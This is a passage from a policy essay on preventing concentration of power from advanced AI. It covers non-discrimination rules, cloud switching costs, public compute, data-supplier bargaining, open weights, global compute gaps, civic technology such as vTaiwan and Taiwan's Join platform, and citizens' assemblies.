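A government can leave a dominant supplier intact and regulate how it treats customers. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, which summarises a study by Korinek and Vipra, argues that providers will need non-discrimination rules as AI becomes an essential service like electricity. Without such rules, a private monopoly could decide arbitrarily who gets access. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that a rival product does little for people who can't change provider, negotiate terms or get a decision reviewed.

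Switching cloud providers is hard. The Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of British customers switched each year. Companies have to rewrite software that relies on one provider's tools, and providers have charged fees for moving data out. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires providers to help customers leave and bans switching charges from January 2027. It is too early to know whether more customers will switch.

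Telephone numbers provide some evidence that such rules work. Until 1993, an American business that changed its toll-free provider lost its number. Brian Viard's *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) found that AT&T cut its prices once customers could keep their numbers. Moving a hospital's AI system is much harder, though, and removing the fees will help less if the hospital still has to rebuild its software and retrain its staff.

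Access rules also fail when the dominant firm can shut rivals out in some other way. In 1956 a settlement forced Bell, AT&T's telephone system, to license its existing patents for free. Watzinger, Schnitzer and two colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that this led to lasting innovation in other industries but had no effect in telecommunications, where Bell could still exclude competitors. A rule that opened one company's models to everyone could fail in the same way if that company also controlled the chips needed to run them.

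Price controls are harder to justify. Goldstein and Salib argue that treating AI companies as utilities would be a disaster, because a regulator would have to decide what a good model looks like while even leading experts disagree about the way forward. Their argument is persuasive as long as several developers compete, but it is much weaker against non-discrimination rules, which don't require a regulator to choose a price or a design.

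### Public compute and public models

Public AI could give researchers, schools and government departments a supplier that answers to voters. The public machines built so far are tiny compared with the largest private ones. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, name SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre. Their figures imply that it has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a common measure of computing power based on one Nvidia H100 chip.

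| Facility | Owner | Approximate H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,160,000 | 100% |
| JUPITER, Germany | European and German public bodies | 24,000 | 2% |
| Alps, Switzerland | Swiss federal universities | 10,750 | 1% |
| CalCompute, California | State of California | Not built | 0% |

In January 2024 the United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers free computing time on machines that government agencies and companies contribute. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the full programme over six years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a single large Chinese data centre has cost well over twice that. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced a far bigger machine, Solstice, with a planned 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.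 It would be perhaps a fifth the size of Colossus 2. Solstice is a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, so it would add public capacity without making the government less dependent on its suppliers.

California's SB 53, the AI safety law described earlier, also set up a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The group's report is due by January 2027, and the state would still have to find the money to build the cluster. The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

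Slow construction widens the gap. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a public facility designed to match today's record that took three years to build would open with about 3% of the record capacity at that time.

The amount of computation doesn't fully explain how capable a model is, however. In September 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, a model they had trained on the Alps supercomputer in over 1,000 languages, and published its weights, code and training data. A standard approximation for training is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Apertus, with its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Epoch AI estimates a similar figure, 5.8 × 10²⁴, for the final training run of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight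 model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 in capability and is far stronger than Apertus, probably because Moonshot had better training methods, ran more experiments beforehand and faced fewer restrictions on data.

This supports Goldstein and Salib's doubts about publicly funded competitors. They point out that private money for AI is already plentiful but skilled researchers are scarce, and that a government would have to outbid the richest companies in the world to hire them. But a public model doesn't need to lead the market to be useful. A benefits agency that can run a year-old model on public machines has an alternative if its supplier raises prices or makes political demands. Governments could provide that alternative sooner and more cheaply by running existing open-weight models than by training their own. They would still need enough machines to serve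 the public, which most programmes lack.

### Bargaining by people who supply data

Writers, journalists, scientists and ordinary users produce the information that AI companies train on, but individually they have almost no bargaining power. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) explain in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero and most of its value goes to whoever has the scale to exploit it. They want producers to form coalitions that negotiate over payment and permitted uses. They also want governments to declare such coalitions legal, since antitrust law normally forbids sellers from agreeing on prices.

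News publishers have tried something similar. Australia passed a law in 2021 that threatened Google and Facebook with compulsory arbitration if they didn't pay for news, and the companies signed deals reportedly worth more than A$200 million a year. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, said it would not renew its deals. When Canada passed its own law, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year and Meta removed news from its platforms. Publishers could bargain with Google but not with Meta because only Google needed them.

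The largest payment for AI training data came from a lawsuit. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to authors whose work it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors' leverage came from the piracy. A company that had bought one copy of each book might have owed them nothing beyond the purchase price.

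In the bargaining illustration used earlier, data would add to L, the output that people can withhold. It would add a lot if AI companies needed a constant supply of new human knowledge, as Vincent and colleagues expect, but little if Goldstein and Salib are right that models now improve mainly by practising in artificial environments. Nobody can withdraw the data that AI companies already hold, so private records that no AI company has yet collected, such as those of hospitals and engineering firms, are probably a better basis for bargaining than published text.

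High payments for data could also protect the companies they are aimed at, because a new competitor or a university could not raise $1.5 billion as Anthropic could. Coalitions could avoid this by charging a share of revenue instead of a fixed fee, and by letting public and non-profit projects use their data for free.

### The diffusion strategy

Drago and Laine, who proposed the intelligence curse, want to spread AI itself as widely as possible. They argue that society should first build defences against AI-enabled catastrophes, and then spread tools that make people more productive. Defence comes first because a disaster, or even a near miss, would give governments a reason to put AI under tight central control, which they consider the surest way to bring about the curse.

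Their defences include checks on people who order synthetic DNA, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air. They would also use AI to rewrite old, insecure software. Governments would fund this on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines.

The approach builds on *My techno-optimism* (2023) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin called for "d/acc", which means deliberately speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and don't require anyone to hold central power. For example, a vaccine can protect people from a biological attack without giving a government control over them, whereas mass surveillance might stop the same attack but would restrict their liberty much more. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he accepted that this approach might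 not be enough. He suggested that large AI chips could require regular authorisation from several international bodies, so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. This mechanism would be very centralised, even if several bodies had to agree to use it.

For the second step, Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that people direct, instead of agents that replace them. Small firms would adapt models to their local knowledge. There is good evidence that such tools can especially help less skilled workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents by 15% on average, with the largest gains among novices. If people's work stays useful, they keep the ability to withhold it, which a dividend can't give them.

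Competition works against this plan, because an agent that needs no supervision may soon be cheaper than a person with a good tool. Drago and Laine recognise that agents may eventually outcompete people using tools. They hope to lengthen the period before that happens, so that more people can acquire assets, skills and political influence. In 2025 they expected this period to last at least a few years, citing the success of a coding tool that kept the programmer in charge. Coding has since moved quickly towards agents that work alone, so the period now looks shorter.

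Open weights are the most direct way to diffuse AI, and the hardest to reverse. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or stop them from removing its safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. These fixes appear in Firefox's public code before users receive the update.

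If the lag between closed and open models stays at six or seven months for cyber capabilities, developers who discover a dangerous ability in a closed model have that long to prepare before anyone can download a model that shares it. That may be enough time to ship software updates faster, but it is not enough to install new ventilation in hospitals or build a national system for detecting diseases. It would be reasonable to welcome open releases by default but delay those with serious biological capabilities until these slower defences exist. Such a rule would only work if Chinese developers followed it too, since they release most of the strongest open models.

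Free weights also spread power less than they seem to, because running a model takes hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters, which fill 500 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each. The best graphics cards for home computers hold 32 gigabytes. Smaller models can run on consumer hardware, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that they matched the frontier within a year or less. But a person with one graphics card can run a single capable assistant, while the owner of the Colossus 2 data centre can run an enormous number at once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. The owners of data centres are therefore likely to keep their advantage even if every model is free. Open models complement public compute and access rules but can't replace them.

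### Countries without frontier compute

Computing power is distributed even more unequally between countries than between companies. The billion-dollar investments in it are overwhelmingly American. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three American sites at the top, each with over 800 megawatts of capacity, about the average electricity use of San Diego.

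China is the nearest competitor. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. They attribute the gap to American export controls, which limit the quality of Huawei's chips, rather than to an energy shortage. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

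Comparing single sites understates the computing power available to Chinese companies, because they also rent machines abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that they will have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site. Rented capacity is less secure than owned capacity, though, since the United States could try to cut it off.

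China's models have suffered much less than its chip supply. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but are level with China in AI models. China leads in energy and dominates critical raw materials. Each side therefore controls something the other needs, which limits what either can impose on the other.

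Most countries have no such leverage. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) found that the largest cloud companies kept AI chips in only around 30 countries. Some of these had only older chips, suited to running models but not to training advanced ones. India, with 18% of the world's people, had gathered about 38,000 AI chips for its subsidised public programme by late 2025. Even if every chip were as good as an H100, together they would have 3% of Colossus 2's computing power.

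These countries can rent computing from American cloud companies or buy chips, and for now a Chinese alternative is hard to get. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has paused its plans to sell AI chips worldwide. Merger control and separation do little for such countries, because the companies they depend on are under the jurisdiction of foreign courts. Open weights help more, because a ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides, as long as it has machines to run it on. Neighbouring countries could share the cost of those machines, as European governments did with the JUPITER supercomputer, and a regional facility for running models would need far fewer chips than one for training them.

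## Why civic technology depends on governments adopting it

Public computing and open models can give people access to AI without giving them any say over their government. Civic technology, meaning digital tools that help citizens inform themselves, deliberate and influence officials, could give them that say. Many of these tools now use AI to sort or summarise opinions. So far they have changed who holds power mainly where a government adopted them, meaning it committed to using them and to answering or acting on the results.

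### From opinion to decision

People's views pass through four stages on the way to becoming policy: a tool collects them, someone combines them into a summary or proposal, officials respond, and a body with legal authority makes a binding decision. Software has made collecting and summarising much cheaper, but it doesn't by itself change the later stages, because officials can read an accurate summary of what people want and ignore it. The argument for adoption is that a tool changes who holds power only if a public body must respond to its results.

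Making proposals easier to submit can even reduce each citizen's influence. Suppose a ministry has enough staff to study 50 proposals a year and adopts ten of them. If a new website raises the number of proposals from 200 to 20,000, the ministry still adopts ten, and each proposal's chance of adoption falls from 5% to 0.05%. The rate in Madrid was even lower. Noveck reports in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that the city's online platform attracted almost half a million sign-ups and 28,000 proposals, of which one became policy.

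*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes levels for judging how much power a democratic process has. At the lowest levels, a process only informs decisions or specifies options for someone else to choose from. At higher levels, it makes binding decisions and may start automatically when a set condition arises, such as a company's plan to release a new AI model. At the highest level, citizens also control the rules for when such processes start. The framework assesses the quality of a process separately, so a fair and well-run consultation can still have almost no power.

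### How vTaiwan worked

The best-known test of these ideas is vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers have run since 2015 while official support came and went. It grew out of a protest in March 2014, when students and activists occupied Taiwan's parliament for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. A community of volunteer programmers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") broadcast and documented the occupation. That December, a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, went to a g0v event and asked for help building a platform where the whole country could discuss policy, according to Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021).

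A topic went forward only if both a government body and a vTaiwan facilitator agreed to take it on. Participants then gave their views online for about a month. After that, experts, officials and the people most affected held a livestreamed meeting. The last step was an attempt to turn any rough consensus into a guideline or a bill.

Much of the online discussion ran on Polis, an open-source program. Users write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which gives trolls fewer ways to disrupt the discussion. The program treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, places people with similar rows close together on a map, and divides the participants into groups.

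Polis highlights statements that appeal across groups. One of its measures takes the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies those shares together. Suppose one group has 200 members and another has 100. If 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 190 supporters out of 300 and scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement that 60% of each group supports has 180 supporters, ten fewer, but scores 0.36. Anyone who wants their statement near the top therefore has a reason to write something that opponents can accept.

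The method can't correct for who takes part. vTaiwan's participants were volunteers and, according to Participedia, probably better off than the average citizen. Their agreement is useful for finding a compromise, but it is weak evidence of what the country wants.

### Uber and online alcohol sales

Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013 and taxi drivers fought it. When vTaiwan took up the dispute in 2015, more than 4,500 people voted on 145 statements, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan*. The voters split into a group that favoured Uber and one about twice as large that opposed it. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes how each side then began writing statements about shared concerns such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven statements gained nearly universal support. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer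 who later became digital minister, presented them in talks with Uber and the taxi drivers, and the government adopted rules along the same lines.

Some of the seven points of consensus were easy to agree on because they were vague. Almost everyone can support "a fair regulatory regime", which leaves officials to decide what is fair. The consensus also did not end the conflict. Taiwan sharply raised its fines for unlicensed passenger services, and Uber suspended its business there in February 2017. It returned two months later, working with licensed car rental companies.

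An agreement reached on vTaiwan about online alcohol sales never became law. Officials, merchants and child-protection groups had argued over the rules for about four years. In March 2016 some 450 people discussed them on vTaiwan, and within weeks they agreed that only a few platforms should sell alcohol online, and that buyers should pay by credit card and collect their purchases at convenience stores, where staff could turn children away. The government put these ideas into a bill and sent it to parliament in late April. The next month a new president, Tsai Ing-wen, took office, and her administration withdrew every pending bill.

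Participants reached a workable agreement in both cases. The alcohol agreement failed because it depended on a government that was about to leave office, and nothing obliged the next one to take it up.

### The 26 pieces of legislation

Noveck writes that vTaiwan let more than 200,000 people help craft 26 pieces of national legislation. Both figures are too generous. g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* gives 26 as the number of topics discussed by February 2018, and adds that 80% of them led to some "decisive government action". In a January 2020 interview on archive.tw (2020), Tang said that only a few drafts had passed parliament. A transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has Tang giving the total as "half a dozen laws, and regulations". As for the 200,000, Participedia reports that this was the size of the mailing list, and that discussions on Polis drew between 350 and 2,300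 people in the years up to 2017. (The Uber debate drew more by other counts.)

Counting laws can also miss successes. Tang mentions a discussion of cyberbullying in which participants concluded that no new law was needed. But the 80% figure is a weak measure of influence too, because "government action" can mean almost anything and much of the evidence comes from people who built or ran the process. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, which Tang co-wrote, repeats the figure but applies it to "legislative action" on 28 issues.

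### Decline and revival

In July 2016 Taiwan's new premier said that all important national issues should go through a process like vTaiwan. No law required this, and the government used vTaiwan only for questions about the digital economy. C.L. Kao, one of g0v's founders, wanted it used for pensions and labour reform, which affected far more people. In 2018 Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". He later said the government had not used it for any major decision since 2018.

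In the 2020 interview, Tang acknowledged that vTaiwan's results had force because a minister, first Jaclyn Tsai and then Tang, was willing to summon the right officials. A clause in a digital communications bill would have replaced this reliance on individual ministers with a legal requirement that the cabinet respond to citizen-led forums. Parliament did not pass it, partly because the president had promised a new digital ministry that could take over the job. The ministry opened in August 2022 with Tang in charge, but vTaiwan still has no right to an official response.

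The decline had other causes besides the missing duty. The process demanded a lot of unpaid work, and the pandemic stopped the weekly dinners that held the community together. But both problems are worse for volunteers who doubt that anyone in government will act on their work.

vTaiwan revived in 2023 with an OpenAI grant programme on public input into AI. It now has five to seven active contributors, about 50 participants at each event and no direct government support, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. The volunteers use Polis to map opinion and chatbots to summarise it. Participants then vote on the summaries, which is a useful check because AI can distort what people mean. At one event, AI software meant to remove offensive wording replaced a Mandarin term with "basic labour of the fraud gangsters". The term can mean either an ordinary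 driver or a fraud gang's cash collector.

The group says Taiwan's human rights commission used some of its feedback in recommendations on a draft AI law. Parliament passed the law in December 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare*, 2025), but it is hard to know whether the feedback changed the final text. To get a response to their concerns about an anti-fraud law, the volunteers filed a petition on Join, a government platform whose rules entitled them to one.

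### Join and the White House petitions

Join opened in 2015, a few months after vTaiwan. Any legal resident can submit a proposal to the national government. If 5,000 people support it, the responsible agencies must discuss it and give a reasoned reply. Ministries have participation officers, civil servants who bring the right departments together. The officers also choose about two cases a month for detailed meetings with the petitioners, and had handled 60 cases by January 2020.

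In one early case, a group of businesswomen asked the government to lift its restrictions on menstrual cups. They gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and regulators approved the proposal in March 2017. Join also covers subjects that vTaiwan never did, such as school starting times and fishing in a marine park. But by June 2022, only 289 of 13,853 proposals had enough support to qualify for a reply, and agencies can still refuse the proposals they reply to.

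The Obama administration made a similar promise with much less effect. Micah Sifry, who covered it as a journalist, describes this in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues. In March 2009 the White House invited questions about the economy and let the public vote on them. It received over 100,000 questions and 3.6 million votes within days. Several of the most popular questions asked about legalising marijuana to raise tax revenue. Obama joked about these at a televised event, the press treated the voting as a prank, and the White House quietly dropped it.

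The Obama White House's petition site, We the People, opened in September 2011 and promised an official response to any petition that gained 5,000 signatures in 30 days. Less than two weeks later, the White House raised the threshold to 25,000, and in January 2013 it raised it again to 100,000. By July 2016 it had answered 227 of the 268 qualifying petitions, but those from 2013 waited 271 days on average. Sifry finds only two with important results. One led to a law letting people unlock their mobile phones, and the other prompted Obama to support state bans on therapy that tries to change young people's sexual orientation.

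A duty to reply to petitions is worth little if the person replying can't change anything. In Washington, the staff who wrote the replies mostly had no power over the policy, and they could delay a reply that might embarrass the president. Taiwan's advantage was that once a petition qualified, particular officials had the job of finding out whether the proposal could work. The higher threshold in the United States doesn't explain the difference. Relative to population, 100,000 signatures there was only about one and a half times as demanding as 5,000 in Taiwan, and about 2% of petitions qualified on both sites.

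### Assemblies in Iceland, Ireland and Paris

After its banks collapsed in 2008, Iceland asked 25 citizens from outside parliament to draft a new constitution. They published drafts online in 2011 and invited comments. Alexander Hudson found in *When Does Public Participation Make a Difference?* (2018) that nearly 10% of the public's written proposals changed the text. In October 2012, two-thirds of voters in an advisory referendum said the draft should be the basis of a new constitution. But in Iceland, parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. Parliament never held a final vote on the draft, and the parties that won the 2013 election dropped it.

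Ireland got a binding result with very little technology. In 2016 its parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge to consider abortion, among other subjects. Parliament's resolution required the government to respond to every recommendation and, if it accepted one, to give a timetable for any related referendum. In April 2017, 64% of the members voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee then studied the assembly's report, and in May 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by 66% to 34%.

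The assembly may have changed few voters' minds. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly's main effect was probably on politicians, who had avoided the subject for decades and could now point to a careful recommendation from ordinary people. An assembly also doesn't guarantee that voters will approve the resulting proposal. In 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care that came from a later assembly, after the government had changed the wording.

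Paris wrote its permanent citizens' assembly into the city council's rules in 2021. Members worked with politicians and civil servants to turn 43 ideas about homelessness into 20 measures, and the council passed them as a bill in July 2024. Claudia Chwalisz, whose organisation promotes such assemblies, calls this the first time a major political body directly passed a law that a citizens' assembly had written. She credits the joint drafting, which let officials raise practical objections while citizens could still answer them.

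Taiwan's government has also sponsored an assembly. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how 447 citizens met online in small groups in March 2024 to discuss AI-generated deception. Tang says that more than 85% were happy with the resulting package and that parliament had passed the necessary laws by July. Tang also cites official figures showing that investment scams using faked videos fell by over 94% in 2025. The response was impressively fast, but the ministry that ran the assembly already wanted to act, so the case is better evidence that deliberation can help a willing government than that it can persuade a reluctant one.

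| Case | What officials had to do | Where it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vTaiwan on Uber | Nothing by law, though ministers supported it | New regulations |
| vTaiwan on alcohol sales | Nothing by law | A bill, withdrawn by the next government |
| Join | Give reasons once 5,000 people support a proposal | Official replies and some changes in policy |
| We the People | Reply, by the White House's own promise | Official replies, with two important results |
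| Iceland's constitution | Nothing, since the referendum was advisory | A draft that parliament never adopted |
| Ireland's assembly on abortion | Respond to each recommendation | A change to the constitution |
| Paris's assembly on homelessness | Work with the assembly under the council's rules | A bill that the council passed |

### The Habermas Machine

AI could make deliberation like Ireland's much cheaper. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment so far, which tested a Google DeepMind system on 5,734 people in Britain. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people debating under ideal conditions can reach agreement.

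Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these, criticised the winner in writing, and then ranked revised statements. A round took about 15 minutes.

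To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and had one member of each mediate. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges rated the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries.

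The criticism stage also helped. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people simply favoured whatever they read last, the researchers also compared revisions that used the members' criticisms with revisions that ignored them. Members ranked the revisions that used their criticisms higher.

Groups moved closer together after working with the AI, but not after merely reading one another's opinions. A LessWrong post, *Habermas Machine*, adds that human mediators increased agreement about as much as the AI did. The mediators came from the same pool as the other participants, so professionals might have done better. The AI's advantage is speed. It writes in seconds what takes a person several minutes, which would matter a great deal if thousands of groups met at once.

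The experiment tested only whether AI can combine opinions. No official had to read the statements, and no one gained or lost anything from them. In a real decision about, say, a tax on AI companies, the companies would have a reason to recruit participants, and participants would have a reason to exaggerate. Someone would also have to choose the question and the rule for combining rankings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up paper, points out that changing this rule can give minorities more weight. It also reports that the revised statements already gave minority views more than their proportional share. That may be good, but whoever sets the rule has political power, and in the experiment the researchers held that power.

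### Who builds, pays for and uses the tools

Governments buy little civic technology, which affects what developers build. Remesh, whose software lets organisations question large groups at once, has raised over $40 million from investors, including one round intended to help it enter the $71 billion market research industry. Cortico, a non-profit that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received $2 million from the Knight Foundation for a platform that records community conversations. Investors may push a company towards corporate clients, and a foundation can change its priorities before a tool has found a lasting user.

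Procurement favours established firms as well. Public bodies get most of their public input through surveys and focus groups, which large polling companies have experience selling to them. Those companies can also buy newer firms, as YouGov did with the AI firm Yabble in 2024. The participation platforms Polis and Decidim are free to use, but many agencies have no technical staff to run them. This market may produce good tools for measuring opinion for clients, but few that commit those clients to any action.

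The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* describes government use of AI for citizen participation as "many pilots, little scaling", and attributes this to reluctance among officials, a lack of skills and guidance, and contracts that make it hard to change supplier. From 2023 to 2025, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain developed three prototypes with OECD help. All three were still in testing when the OECD described them, and only Portugal's was planned for a national participation platform.

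A government can use civic technology regularly without giving the public more power. Britain's government has built Consult, an AI tool that sorts the public's responses to consultations, and first used it on real responses in 2025, for a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool can save officials a lot of reading, but ministers have no more duty to follow the responses than they did when civil servants sorted them by hand.

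### Influence without official adoption

Civic tools can have some effect even when governments don't adopt them. The occupation of Taiwan's parliament stalled the trade agreement even though no ministry had adopted the protesters' software. In the earlier bargaining illustration, a tool for organising can raise p, the chance that people act together, and a tool for exposing misconduct can raise q, the chance that voters remove a government that ignores them.

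Automation makes q more important. Once the output that people can withhold has fallen to 6, raising p from 0.5 to 1 adds only 3 to what the elite will concede. If leaders would lose 54 by being removed, raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 5.4. Tools that help voters judge their government could therefore be more valuable in an automated economy than tools that help people strike.

*Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2025) gives examples of influence from outside government. In California, the non-profit news organisation CalMatters collects politicians' speeches, votes and campaign contributions. Its AI looks for oddities, such as a legislator who changes position around the time of a large donation, and passes them to journalists as leads. In Japan, the engineer Takahiro Anno used an AI avatar to answer 8,600 questions from voters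 when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. He came fifth out of 56 candidates and won a seat in the upper house of parliament the next year. His party is building an app that gathers people's views on bills, and promises to use those views when it questions ministers.

Brazil's lawyers use AI to file lawsuits, and the number of new cases has grown by nearly 40% in five years. Sanders and Schneier see lawsuits against the government as a form of civic participation. A person with a valid claim can force the state to answer it, though more lawsuits aren't always good for democracy, since companies can sue too.

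These tools still need institutions that officials can't easily ignore. A lawsuit works because a court has to rule on it. A news story about a donation works because the legislator faces an election, and Anno's avatar mattered because voters could elect him to parliament. Civic technology can do without a ministry's adoption where courts, elections and the press are strong, but it has much less to offer people in countries where they are weak.

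Accuracy matters more for tools that no public body checks. Students in Munich built Wahl.chat, an AI guide to the parties that more than 150,000 people used within four months. Researchers who studied such guides before Germany's 2025 election raised serious concerns about bias and invented answers. In Germany's official voting guide, which has no chatbot, an editorial team writes the questions and the parties supply their own answers.

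### When adoption concentrates power or changes nothing

A government can adopt civic technology and use it against the people it was meant to serve. The US Digital Service, created in 2014, put skilled programmers to work on government services. It helped distribute Covid-19 tests and make veterans' benefits easier to claim. On 20 January 2025, President Trump renamed it and made it the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led. *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power* (Gordon and Kleiman, 2025) cites reports that DOGE scanned federal employees' messages for hostility to Musk or Trump and tried to merge separate records on US residents into one database.

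They are critics, and DOGE's defenders said it needed the data to find waste and fraud. The Digital Service was also built to improve services, so its fate is only indirect evidence about tools for public participation. But those tools carry the same danger, because a platform that records what each citizen thinks about taxes, policing and the president would help a government that wanted to find its opponents. Courts may act too late to prevent such use. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued.

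More often, officials adopt a process and then take from it only what suits them. Kao warned that vTaiwan would become "openwashing", a show of transparency, if governments ignored its results. France came close to this with its climate convention, an assembly of 150 randomly chosen citizens. President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on its proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021 the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

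AI makes participation easier to fake, because an official can ask a language model to predict what citizens would say instead of asking them. The OECD lists this among the risks of AI in public consultation and recommends using AI to give people more chances to take part. Even if the prediction is accurate, citizens who were not asked cannot object to it, learn from one another or hold anyone to a promise.

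### What adoption needs

A duty to respond to petitions does the most good when it falls on someone who can change the policy. That person should have to give reasons by a deadline, as on Taiwan's Join platform, and officials shouldn't be able to raise the signature threshold whenever petitions become inconvenient. Who chooses the topics matters as much. Taiwan's government could decline to discuss pensions on vTaiwan, so a stronger rule would let a set number of citizens add a subject to the agenda.

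When a government commits money to a participatory process, participants have something to decide. Many Brazilian cities have let residents choose how to spend part of the local investment budget, a practice that Porto Alegre began in 1989. Sónia Gonçalves found in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil* (2014) that cities which adopted it spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health, and that fewer infants died. Cities chose whether to take part, so better local government may explain some of the result. Five to seven volunteers can't consult a country of 23 million, so the process also needs its own budget for staff and for in-person meetings that include people who don't use the internet.

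A legal basis helps a process outlast the politicians who started it. *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy* (Liu and Chiang, 2024) studied nine civic technology groups and projects in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea and found that partnerships with government were vulnerable to changes in political will. Porto Alegre suspended its participatory budget process in 2017 under a new mayor. If a law had required the process, its opponents would at least have had to repeal that law in public.

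Finally, the government shouldn't depend on the company that supplies the tool. The OECD advises public bodies to keep ownership of their data and to buy systems that work with other suppliers' products. All ten of the platforms that People Powered rated highest in 2025 are open source, so a city can inspect the code and move to another host. The AI that summarises the discussion is often less open. vTaiwan's volunteers use ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers would have a stake in any discussion about taxing AI companies or limiting what they may release. For these subjects, a public body could run an open-weight model on its own machines, publish its instructions to the model, and let participants vote on whether the summary is accurate.

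## Limits on the governments and companies that hold advanced AI

Taxes, public shareholdings, public computers and consultation platforms all give a government more resources. Officials who meant to stay in power after losing an election could use each of these, much as DOGE took over an agency that an earlier administration had built to improve public services. Company leaders who control the most capable AI could also become very hard to remove. Spreading power therefore requires limits on both government officials and company leaders.

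### Rulers need people who will obey

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Lawmakers climbed the fences, and within three hours the 190 who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it attributed parliament's quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

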